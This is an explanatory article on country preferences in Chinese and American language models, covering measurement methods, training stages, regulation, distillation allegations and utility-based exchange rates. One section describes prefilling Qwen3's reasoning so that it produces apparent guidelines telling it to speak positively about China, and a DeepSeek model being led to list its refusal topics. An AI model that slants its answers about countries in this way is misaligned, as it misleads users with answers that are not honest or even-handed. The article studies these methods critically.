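# Country preferences in Chinese and American language models

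## What the comparison of Chinese and American models is meant to show

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. Users regularly ask them which country was right in a dispute, or which has better universities or brands. The answers often favor some countries over others, and they vary between companies' models. Many leading models come from American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta) or Chinese ones (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu). Researchers compare the two groups to find out where a model's country preferences come from.

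Chinese and American models disagree about American sanctions over Xinjiang, the Chinese region where Western governments accuse Beijing of abusing the Uyghur minority. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked eleven chat models whether the sanctions are more a response to real human rights concerns than interference in China's internal affairs. They also asked the reverse, because some models agree with whatever a question asserts, a habit called acquiescence. Scores run from −2 (most pro-China) to +2 (most pro-American), and a model that agrees with both versions averages zero, so its acquiescence isn't mistaken for an opinion. In English, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored −1.68 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat scored +0.97.

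DeepSeek and GPT each appear to side with their own government, but the other nine models fit this pattern less consistently. Four of the five American models scored between +0.63 and +1.00, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored −0.04. The four Chinese models other than DeepSeek all scored close to zero, between −0.16 and +0.09. The groups do differ on average, but testing only DeepSeek and GPT would have suggested a much starker contrast than the full set supports.

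### Preferences and how researchers measure them

A country preference is a model's consistent tendency to favor one country over another in its judgments, values or recommendations when the case gives no reason to. An answer to the Xinjiang question does not by itself show such a preference, because a model could reach either answer by weighing the facts.

Bladon and Bent (2026) come closer to a clean test in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*. They wrote 79 short scenarios with blanks for two country names. In one, a military aircraft from one country enters the other's airspace and is shot down, killing the crew, and the two governments disagree about whether the pilot entered on purpose. The model has to pick the country that acted more justifiably. Each country takes both roles, so China is the intruder as often as it is the country that fires. A second version asks which country acted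 *less* justifiably, which helps to catch models that tend to pick option A regardless of the question. If a model still favors China most of the time, the events in the scenario don't explain why.

Both studies rely on forced choice, a question that makes the model pick one of a few fixed options. The format produces answers that researchers can count, but it can also create a preference where the model would otherwise have given a neutral answer. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) gave models an American and a Chinese account of each of 14 historical events, but also let them answer that both accounts were equally correct or both wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81% of the time and never called the two equally correct. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B called them equally correct in 38% of its answers, and the figures don't show which account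 it would have chosen in those cases if it had been given only two options.

Bladon and Bent report preferences in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of one answer over another:

log-odds = ln( P(country A) / P(country B) )

A score of zero means the model gives countries A and B equal probability. A score of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of A, or a probability of about 73%, and +3 means about 20 to 1, or 95%. Negative scores favour B by the same amounts. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the odds at +3 are more than seven times those at +1.

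### Two meanings of favouring a country

A model's answers to such questions about many pairs of countries imply a ranking of those countries, called a country ordering. The model's developer origin is the country where its developer has its headquarters, and home bias means favouring that country.

"Favouring" has two meanings, though, and they come apart more often than one might expect. Take three invented models that rate countries from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable):

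| Model (developer origin) | France | United States | China | France minus China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (China) | 4.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| B (United States) | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| C (United States) | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

A model shows absolute favouritism towards a country if it rates that country above other countries, and relative favouritism if it rates the country higher than other models do. All three models rank the countries in the same order, with China last, so none of them shows absolute favouritism towards China. But model A shows relative favouritism towards China, because it rates China more than a point higher than models B and C do.

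Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) distinguish absolute from relative favouritism in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, for which they asked four models to rate world leaders. DeepSeek consistently rated Emmanuel Macron above Xi Jinping, but it rated Xi significantly higher than GPT-4o, Grok or Mistral did. In this result, DeepSeek favours China only relative to the other models.

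Whether a model seems to favour a country depends on which models it is compared with. The gap between A and B in the table could mean that A rates China generously or that B rates it harshly, and we cannot tell which from the numbers. Some models also give lower ratings in general. In the same study, Grok gave world leaders the lowest average ratings, so almost any model would seem to favour almost any leader when compared with Grok. To correct for this, the last column of the table compares each model's rating of China with its own rating of France.

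### Where a preference could enter

Developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a huge corpus, much of it from the web. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this as the first stage and often the one that takes the most computing power and data. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user types in, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions in the same style.

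Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers show the model example answers, reward it for answers that people or other models rate highly, and train it to decline certain requests. The people paid to write or rate answers are called annotators. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from using more computing power when the model is run.

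A country preference could enter at either stage. If most of the articles in the corpus that describe a border clash blame the same country, a model that predicts text well will learn to blame it too. If annotators give higher marks to answers that avoid criticizing a certain government, the assistant will learn to avoid criticizing it, whatever its base model learned. Pacheco, Cavalini and Comarela (2025) add in *Echoes of Power* that the second stage can unintentionally introduce or reinforce a slant.

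The language of the prompt also affects a model's answers, even when the developer and training are the same. On the Xinjiang question, Guey and colleagues scored Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus at +0.01 in English and −1.98 in Mandarin, which is almost as far towards China as the scale goes.

### The logic of a natural experiment

Researchers can look for the source of a model's country preferences by training the model several times and changing one factor each time, as they do with small models. But developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and nobody outside Alibaba can have a second version of Qwen trained with American annotators. So researchers look for a natural experiment, a comparison of groups that circumstances have exposed to different conditions.

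*Natural Experiments*, an overview of the method in public health, traces the idea to John Snow's study of cholera in nineteenth-century London. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, give a modern example. In 2018 the Scottish government set a minimum price for a unit of alcohol, while England had no similar policy. Researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in the two countries before and after the change. The comparison is informative because Scotland and England are alike in many other ways, and because Scotland can also be compared with its own past. A natural experiment needs groups that differ in the cause of interest and in little else. Craig and colleagues warn that selective exposure is always a risk, meaning that the groups may have differed from the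 start in ways that affect the outcome.

Chinese and American developers differ in several ways at once, so comparing their models is a poor way to isolate the effect of any one difference. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, note that a model's region of origin affects its training data, the languages it supports and the moderation of its outputs. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, add architecture and alignment choices (roughly, how a developer shapes the model's behaviour) and conclude that a comparison across origins cannot identify the effect of regulation. Company habits also differ. Guey and colleagues tested one model per Chinese developer, so their data cannot fully separate the effects of Qwen's Chinese origin from those of Alibaba's own practices, and they treat their result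 on origin as an association.

Some of the differences may come from outside the model. When Pacheco and colleagues asked DeepSeek 50 questions through its website, six got no answer. The site began to display a reply, then replaced it with a stock message suggesting another topic, which points to a filter on top of the model. Researchers who download a model and run it themselves avoid this kind of filter.

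The two groups of models also share influences. Developers in both countries train models on web text, much of it in English, and a developer can train a model on the outputs of another developer's model, which is called distillation. These shared influences make the groups more alike, so a small difference between Chinese and American models does not prove that the causes bundled together in the comparison are weak.

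The better studies therefore rely on comparisons within a single model or model family, where most of the differences between Chinese and American models are held fixed. Liu and colleagues keep a request the same and change only the country it concerns. Other researchers change only the prompt language. Bladon and Bent compare each assistant with its base model, which serves as the baseline from before assistant training.

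### Three explanations and what each predicts

According to the *training-text* explanation, models absorb preferences from the text they are trained on, and Chinese developers train their models on more text favourable to China. If so, Chinese models should already favour China before any post-training. Prompt language should also strongly affect the preferences that both Chinese and American models express, because a model asked a question in Chinese draws on what it learned from Chinese text.

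According to the *post-training* explanation, which Bladon and Bent defend, base models from the two countries are much alike, and the assistants diverge because annotators, company policies and legal requirements differ. This need not involve a plan to promote any country. As Bladon and Bent point out, training for another goal, such as harmlessness, could shift country preferences as a side effect.

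The *shared-web* explanation starts from the leakage. If both groups learn mostly from the same largely English-language web, they should rank countries alike, and a Chinese model may well put Western countries on top. Qwen2.5's answers in the study by Salnikov and colleagues fit this, since it chose the American account in 31% of cases and the Chinese one in 21%. The support is thin, because with 14 events and three runs of each, that is only 13 answers against 9. Pacheco and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's and DeepSeek's answers differed less than the two models' own forecasts of American and Chinese disagreement had suggested.

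| Comparison | Training text | Post-training | Shared web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American base models | Chinese ones already favour China | Much alike | Much alike |
| A base model and its own assistant | Little change | Shift towards the developer's country | Little change |
| One model, asked in English and in Chinese | Large shift towards China in Chinese | Shift smaller than the gap between developers | Small shift |
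| Country orderings of Chinese and American assistants | Differ | Differ | Much the same |
| Assistants from different companies in one country | Alike if their corpora are alike | May differ widely | Alike |
| Models whose training text researchers have altered | Preferences follow the text | Little change in the finished assistant | Preferences follow the text |

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, apply the prompt-language test to a related problem, refusals to answer. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They reasoned that if the training text were the whole cause, refusals should be more common in Chinese. They were, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups also narrowed on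 30 less sensitive questions, which would not be expected if a general difference in data or engineering explained it. Pan and Xu take these results as a sign that government regulation plays a part, but warn that an observational study cannot establish the cause.

Their language test assumes that what a model learns from Chinese text mostly affects its Chinese answers, and this weakness also applies when the test is used for country preferences. If the model's English answers are affected too, the gap between languages could be small even if the training text were the only cause of the preference. A large gap is therefore good evidence for the training-text explanation, but a small one is only weak evidence against it. The base-model test has a similar flaw, which Bladon and Bent acknowledge. A neutral score may mean that the base model has no preference, or that it has one that a multiple-choice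 question doesn't reveal.

The explanations can also be true together. Training on the same web text could lead both groups of models to rank countries in the same order, while post-training raises China's rating by a point in Chinese models alone. The ratings would then look like those of models A, B and C, which all rank the countries in the same order, though the Chinese model rates China higher than the other two do. Evidence that Chinese and American models rank countries alike therefore counts against absolute home bias, but it doesn't show where a relative bias comes from.

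## How the training of the two groups differs and what they share

Much of the argument over where country preferences come from rests on the belief that Chinese models learn mainly from Chinese text. Bladon and Bent describe Qwen's base model this way without citing a source, and they treat its near-neutral score on China as strong evidence against the idea that the preferences come from training text. That score is much less surprising if Chinese makes up only a modest part of Qwen's corpus.

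### How much of the training text is Chinese

The developers' technical reports are the best evidence, but they contain few numbers. Developers measure text in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

| Model | Tokens | What the developer disclosed about languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | 2 trillion | 89.7% English, 0.13% Chinese |
| Llama 3 (Meta, 2024) | about 15 trillion | 8% multilingual text, no figure for Chinese |
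| GLM-130B (Zhipu, 2022) | 400 billion | Half English, half Chinese |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu, 2024) | about 10 trillion | Mostly Chinese and English, with a little text in 24 other languages |
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 8.1 trillion | About 12% more Chinese tokens than English ones |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | More languages than before, no shares |
| Qwen (Alibaba, 2023) | up to 3 trillion | A significant portion in English and Chinese |
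| Qwen3 (Alibaba, 2025) | 36 trillion | 119 languages and dialects, no shares |

DeepSeek-V2 is the only recent Chinese model here with a usable figure for the languages in its training data. If its corpus contained only Chinese and English, it would be 53% Chinese and 47% English, but code and other languages lower both shares. Alibaba has given no such figure for Qwen, so Bladon and Bent's description may be right, but nothing in these reports supports it.

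The corpora differ greatly in how much Chinese they contain. Chinese made up only 0.13% of the training text for Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, or about 2.6 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-V2's corpus contains as many as 4.3 trillion Chinese tokens. DeepSeek-V2's corpus may also contain twice as much English as Llama 2's, because it is four times as large. Chinese developers have added a great deal of Chinese text to a large English corpus. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3's training text was 93% English, but in its 2023 report on GPT-4 it did not disclose how it built the dataset.

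*Do language models favor their home countries?*, by Chang and colleagues, gives a very different figure for DeepSeek, with English at 46% of the documents, followed by German, Russian, Japanese, French, Spanish and Chinese, each below 6%. It cites DeepSeek's first technical report, which describes a corpus mainly in Chinese and English and has no such breakdown. Wikipedia's article on Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, gives the same percentage for English and the same order of languages for the archive as of March 2023. The 46% therefore almost certainly describes Common Crawl, which DeepSeek drew on, before DeepSeek filtered the text and added other sources.

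Chang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek rates Western leaders highly because it reflects the views in its training data. The correction matters because this explanation is more plausible if less than 6% of the corpus is Chinese than if half of it is.

The language of a text is only a rough guide to its viewpoint. People in Taiwan write in Chinese, and Chinese state media publish in English and appear in web corpora. Developers also filter the text they collect. DeepSeek reported that it had removed contentious content from DeepSeek-V2's corpus, including values shaped by regional cultures. It said this led to weaker scores on a test of moral judgement that it associated with American values. A company's views on what is contentious can therefore influence a model during pre-training, before annotators rate any of its answers.

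### Who rates the answers

Many of the people who shaped early American assistants were not American. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and none were Chinese. Anthropic recruited many of its raters from US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022).

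A company's instructions to raters plausibly matter more than the raters' nationalities, though nobody seems to have checked. If raters simply passed on their own national loyalties, InstructGPT should have favoured the Philippines and Bangladesh at least as much as the United States. Meta's report on Llama 2 also suggests that instructions matter more. Before letting candidates work as raters, Meta tested how well their judgements matched its guidelines on sensitive topics. It collected over a million comparisons between answers but did not report where the raters lived.

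Newer reports give even less information about raters, partly because people now do less of the rating. In late 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers for harmlessness against a list of written principles. DeepSeek had an earlier model write V3's example answers for tasks such as creative writing and simple questions, and had people check them. The reports on V3, GLM-4 and Qwen3 don't give the raters' nationality or country of residence. Bladon and Bent conclude that developers disclose too little for outsiders to separate the effect of example answers from that of ratings or safety training.

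### What the two governments require

Chinese regulators have more say over annotators than American regulators do. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, require developers to write clear labelling rules and train annotators. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, lists 31 risks and requires labelling rules for each. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

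Article 4 of the interim measures is the part most relevant to country preferences. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that endangers national security and interests or harms China's image. The article also requires them to prevent discrimination on several grounds, including nationality, when they select training data and optimize the model. A model that sides with China whatever the facts arguably breaks the rule against discrimination. But the measures protect only China's image, so a developer has reason to worry more about an answer that insults China than about one that insults another country.

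TC260-003 requires a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%. It also requires a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse, on subjects such as China's political system, image, culture and history, with a refusal rate of no more than 5%. The model has to answer these questions and keep its answers within the rules. This gives developers a reason to train for acceptable answers about China, which are closer to a country preference than refusals are.

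The rules also cover the training data. Under TC260-003, developers may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful by Chinese standards, and they must combine any foreign text sensibly with domestic text. Regulation could therefore shift a base model as well as an assistant, so web text alone may not explain a base model's preference for China.

The interim measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, not research or services offered only abroad. But when a developer trains one model for both markets, the training it does to comply with the measures also shapes the model used abroad. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) uses a study of Qwen to argue that openly released models can carry socialist core values across borders in this way.

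American law has no counterpart to Article 4. The closest is President Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its main example of an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it sets no rule for how models should describe foreign countries. Companies that do not sell to the government can ignore it. Any home bias in American models is therefore more likely to come from their training text or from company choices than from a legal duty.

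### The guidelines that Qwen3 produced

Researchers have tried to get a Chinese model to reveal rules of this kind. Models such as Qwen3 write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user who runs the model can write the first line of that reasoning. In the China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (February 2026), researchers asked Qwen3 about China's international reputation. They began its reasoning with a sentence about needing to remember its fine-tuning knowledge of what to say about China, followed by the start of a numbered list.

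Qwen3 completed the list with instructions to stay positive and constructive, focus on China's achievements, avoid negative or critical statements, give specific examples and answer in English. It produced the same list in repeated runs. When the researchers replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the instructions were to use neutral and objective language instead. When they asked about China's reputation for human rights, Qwen3 added an instruction to avoid direct references to Western countries or their standards.

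Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* presented the lists as Qwen3's "internal parameters", which is a stronger claim than the method supports. The opening line assumes that Alibaba trained the model to follow rules about China, and a language model will continue such a line plausibly whether or not the rules exist. The other three countries are a useful control because they show that the line alone does not produce positive instructions. However, Qwen3 may still have absorbed press reports about Chinese censorship and be writing the rules that a reader of those reports would expect. Giving an American model the same opening line would help test this possibility, but the China Media Project does not report doing so.

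Another reason for caution comes from the earlier work that this method follows. Can Rager and David Bau got a DeepSeek model to list the topics it should refuse, and got a completely different list when they asked in Chinese. A fixed set of memorized rules should not change so much with the language.

The evidence for the reported contrast between the United States and the two smaller countries is also weak. The lists for Kenya and Belgium told the model to avoid political or sensitive topics, and the American list did not, which the China Media Project suggests could leave room for criticism of the United States. But the American list told the model to avoid phrases that might sound like political statements, which is much the same instruction. The difference between China and the other countries is a stronger finding, with some support from outside Alibaba. *Guided Intelligence*, a study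 by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency of China-linked models from ten companies, found subtle steering on China's global reputation as well as ordinary censorship.

### Common sources and copied answers

Despite these differences, developers in both countries start from much of the same material. Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3 and 67% for Meta's first LLaMA, and DeepSeek also drew on it. Zhipu took the English half of GLM-130B's corpus from the Pile, a collection assembled by the US-based group EleutherAI.

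Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is a more direct link because those answers come from a finished assistant. The best-known dispute concerns Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. According to WDEZ's *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's model Fable and had built an internal platform for distilling American models on a large scale.

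Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reported that Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, responded to the accusation that Kimi had copied from Anthropic by pointing out that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record. The timing is evidence against Moonshot having built K3 from Fable's answers, but Moonshot could still have used them in a late round of post-training, or copied from older Claude models earlier.

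Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, publicly thanked Kratsios and described illicit distillation as theft and industrial espionage, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) and asserted that many American companies distil Chinese models.

Public evidence on K3 itself is limited. Researchers cited in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) noted that officials had offered little to support the claim of IP theft. American officials later said they had found watermarks from American models in K3 and other Chinese models, according to Asia Times.

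The allegations now cover the developers whose models appear most often in research on country preferences. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematic distillation, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The six include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, which develops GLM and was formerly called Zhipu. That month, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to Alibaba and said the aim was to improve Qwen, according to WDEZ. In February, Anthropic had counted 16 million exchanges for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together, according to Fortune (2026).

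A simple example shows what copying does to a comparison. Suppose an American model rates China 2.2 out of 5, and a Chinese developer's own post-training would produce a rating of 3.4. The real difference between the two ways of training is 1.2 points. Now suppose the Chinese developer takes half its example answers from the American model, and that the result is a simple average of the two influences. The Chinese model then rates China 2.8, and a researcher who compares the models finds a gap of only 0.6. If the American developer also takes a tenth of its examples from the Chinese side, its own rating rises to 2.32 and the gap falls to 0.48. In general:

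measured gap = (1 − share copied by the Chinese developer − share copied by the American developer) × real gap

Real training is not a simple average, but when the copied answers include judgements about countries, any gap that remains between the two groups probably understates the real difference.

How much this copying affects country preferences depends on what the developers copied. Answers to programming problems contain few opinions about China. Anthropic alleges, according to WDEZ, that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live customer conversations through Claude and trained on its replies. Those conversations could include politics, so Claude's replies to them are more likely to pass on country preferences. A developer could still filter out or rewrite the political answers.

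The security agencies describe extraction since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Of the models that Bladon and Bent tested, Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024 and Zhipu released GLM-4 9B that June. The alleged campaigns therefore can't explain much about their results, though earlier copying remains possible. The campaigns are a more serious problem for studies of 2026 models, such as the comparison by Guey and colleagues.

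### Other differences that come with origin

A Chinese and an American model in the same study may also differ in size and age. Bladon and Bent used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so that each would run on one graphics card. This makes their models comparable with each other, but Kimi K3 is more than 300 times as large, and a small model's preferences may not carry over to it. Their models also come from different periods. Baichuan 2 dates from September 2023, before Google released the first version of Gemma, and the study also includes the fourth version. Developers changed their post-training methods a good deal between those two releases, so part of a gap between the two models could reflect their age.

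Many studies use one model per developer, and Chang and colleagues used one, DeepSeek, for the whole of China. With only one model, any behavior specific to DeepSeek, such as its filtering of regional values, would look like a trait of Chinese AI. Running more surveys on DeepSeek would make its ratings more precise, but researchers would need to test models from other Chinese developers to learn whether they share the behavior.

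## Asking models to rate countries and trade them off

A chatbot asked whether Chinese lives are worth more than American ones will probably answer that all lives are equal. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested models indirectly by giving them many choices between two outcomes and working out how much a model must value each outcome to choose as it did. From those values they calculated how many lives in one country the model treats as equal to one life in another. Later studies, including some with Chinese models, adapted the method.

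### How choices become exchange rates

Each question describes two outcomes, A and B, and asks, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model must reply with only a letter. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the outcomes because some models tend to pick one letter. If a model picks outcome x in 80% of the answers, its estimated probability of preferring x is 80%.

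The next step is to give every outcome a utility, a number for how much the model values it. Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of an outcome varies somewhat from one answer to the next, with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Φ turns the gap between the two means into the probability that the model prefers x to y. The probability is 50% when the means are equal and rises as x's mean increases relative to y's. A program searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the model's choices. The fit is poor if the choices are circular, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular.

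To compare countries, the researchers used outcomes that differ in the number of lives, N, as well as in the country. They then fitted a logarithmic curve for each country:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b is the utility of a single life, because ln 1 is zero, and a shows how strongly the model responds to larger numbers. Each doubling of N adds the same amount of utility. To find how many lives in country B equal a given number in country A, set the two utilities equal and solve for N_B:

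a_A ln N_A + b_A = a_B ln N_B + b_B

N_B = exp( (a_A ln N_A + b_A − b_B) / a_B )

Two invented countries, A and B, both have a = 0.5, but b is 1.0 for A and 0.2 for B. Ten lives in A have a utility of 0.5 × 2.30 + 1.0 = 2.15. The same utility in B requires ln N_B = (2.15 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 3.90, which is about 50 lives, so one life in A counts as much as five in B. Because the slopes are equal, this rate holds for any number of lives. If B's slope were 0.4, the rate would be about 7 lives in B per life in A when comparing one life in A, and about 13 when comparing ten. A single exchange rate can hide this variation.

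Such rates can also sound more extreme than the choices behind them. If each outcome in the first example has a variance of 0.5, the model picks one life in A over one in B 79% of the time. If both slopes are then halved to 0.25, that percentage stays the same, but the exchange rate rises from 5 to about 25. A very high rate may therefore mean that a model strongly prefers one country's people, or that its choices depend little on how many people each option would save.

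### American models put American lives near the bottom

In a test of how models trade off lives in different countries, GPT-4o, an American model, showed the opposite of home bias. Among eleven countries, it valued lives in Nigeria most and lives in the United States least. It valued lives in Pakistan above those in China, and lives in China above those in the United States. It treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. Arctotherium (2025), a blogger who reran the experiment, puts the rate for Nigeria at roughly 20 American lives to one Nigerian life.

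Arctotherium did the rerun because none of the models in the original paper were still close to the frontier. Aigazine reported his country figures for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were based on choices about saving people from terminal illness.

| Country | Place in GPT-4o's order | Place in Claude Sonnet 4.5's order | Claude's value for one life (United Kingdom = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1 | 1 | 10.8 |
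| Pakistan | 2 | 3 | 3.3 |
| India | 3 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Brazil | 4 | 5 | 1.3 |
| China | 5 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Japan | 6 | 7 | 0.95 |
| Italy | 7 | 8 | 0.75 |
| France | 8 | 10 | 0.41 |
| Germany | 9 | 11 | 0.40 |
| United Kingdom | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| United States | 11 | 9 | 0.59 |

The two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.85, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The six rich countries take the bottom six places in both, which suggests that the models respond more to wealth or need than to views of particular nations. For Claude, one Chinese life counts for about 4.4 American ones. Two American models value Chinese lives above American ones, so the same preference in a Chinese model would not be enough to show home bias.

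Neither set of country figures includes a Chinese model. The rerun included DeepSeek V3.1 and V3.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, but the results for them concern groups such as races, sexes and kinds of immigrants. On race, the company that made a model mattered more than the company's country. DeepSeek V3.1 was almost indistinguishable from OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the Claude models differed noticeably from all three.

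Immigration was an exception. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, valued native-born Americans about four times as highly as skilled immigrants, while GPT-5, an American model, valued most immigrant groups two to three times as highly as native-born Americans. Hardly anyone would predict this difference from national loyalty.

Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities for Chinese models, including 14 versions of Qwen, but they give country exchange rates only for GPT-4o. They report that the utilities of more capable models are more alike, whichever company built them, and suggest that overlapping pre-training data is the cause, which would fit the shared-web explanation. However, they compared finished assistants, so similar post-training or distillation could have produced the same convergence. The outcomes in their study also ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid impact, so two models'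 utilities can be similar overall even if the models rate China differently.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, a 2026 adaptation, includes a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, alongside GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.3. Each model chooses which of two countries it would rather see gain influence and which it trusts more to be a force for good. These questions are about countries as powers rather than the lives of their people, so the dashboard does not replicate the exchange rates. A model could easily value Nigerian lives above German ones and still prefer that Germany gain influence.

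The dashboard converts the choices into Elo scores, as used in chess. A gap of 100 points means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or 0.58 in log-odds. The dashboard has models give a short reason before each choice and drops refusals. If DeepSeek refused more often when China was one of the options, China's score would depend only on the comparisons DeepSeek answered.

### Wording, option order and forced answers

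Small changes in wording can greatly change exchange rates. In Arctotherium's rerun, Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" above every other immigration-related group, and "illegal aliens" below every group except immigration officers. Both terms describe the same people, so the model's answers can't be a stable valuation of their lives. The model seems to have responded to the tone of the phrase, or to the kind of writer who uses it. Country names also have associations, though they don't come in friendly and hostile versions in the same way.

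The standard question is also ambiguous because it presents the options as observations and asks which implied state of the world the model prefers. News that a hundred Nigerians have recovered from a terminal illness might imply that Nigerian hospitals have improved. A model may prefer this to the same news about Germans because it implies better health care, not because the model values Nigerian lives more.

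Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their results survive superficial changes to the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, including Chinese, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long stretches of code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed highly correlated across these versions. This is good evidence that the choices aren't random, but weaker evidence that the country rankings are stable. The checks seem to have used the general set of outcomes, and a model that always ranks an asteroid impact last can produce a high correlation even if Japan and China change places.

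*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares the rankings that models, including Qwen, give in different deployment contexts, the settings in which developers use a model. The rank correlation between Qwen's orderings in different contexts averaged 0.82 over six kinds of outcome. It was 0.96 for money but only 0.42 for human lives in seven regions of the world. Qwen's overall values thus looked fairly stable, but its ranking of lives, the part that bears on country preference, changed considerably. Reporting its ordering from one context as its general ordering would therefore be overclaiming.

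The order of the options is less of a problem. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose A whichever outcome was listed there, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to pick a letter. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50% probability, and the fitted utilities then predict choices not used in the fitting much better. Studies that ask in only one order are therefore hard to trust.

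Forced choice is harder to defend. When other researchers gave GPT-4o a neutral option, it consistently valued human lives equally regardless of nationality. *Utility Engineering*'s first author has also said that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before they answer. The published rates therefore come from models that had to choose and answered without reasoning first.

In a separate test, Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities predict more than the choice of a letter. But that test did not concern countries. GPT-4o's exchange rates are best read as a tendency in how it breaks ties, which could still affect a system that has to rank patients or aid projects and cannot declare a tie.

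### Ratings on a five-point scale

A rating scale avoids part of this problem because it has a neutral point. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang and colleagues had models rate countries and leaders from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral. Over three days in March 2025, they collected 5,000 answers from OpenAI's model, 1,200 from DeepSeek, 3,000 from Grok and 10,000 from a model made by the French company Mistral. They call the OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini in one place and GPT-4o in others.

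All four models rated Russia and China lowest among the places in the survey, which also included the United States, Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong. DeepSeek rated Russia and China higher than the other models did, but it gave its highest ratings to Taiwan and Japan, which one would not expect from a model that follows Beijing's foreign policy. A model that treats Taiwan as part of China could rate the island highly without approving of its government, but that would not explain the high rating for Japan.

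The ratings of leaders followed a similar pattern. All the models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy above neutral and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump below it. All except DeepSeek also rated Xi Jinping below neutral. DeepSeek rated Xi favourably on domestic policy and international relations, somewhat favourably on the environment and slightly below neutral on human rights.

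Home bias explains only part of this. The two American models disapproved of the sitting American president, and Mistral's model did not rate Macron higher than the others did. DeepSeek was relatively favourable to Putin as well as Xi. It may have learned to be lenient towards governments that the Western press criticises, or Chinese text about Russia may be more favourable than English text.

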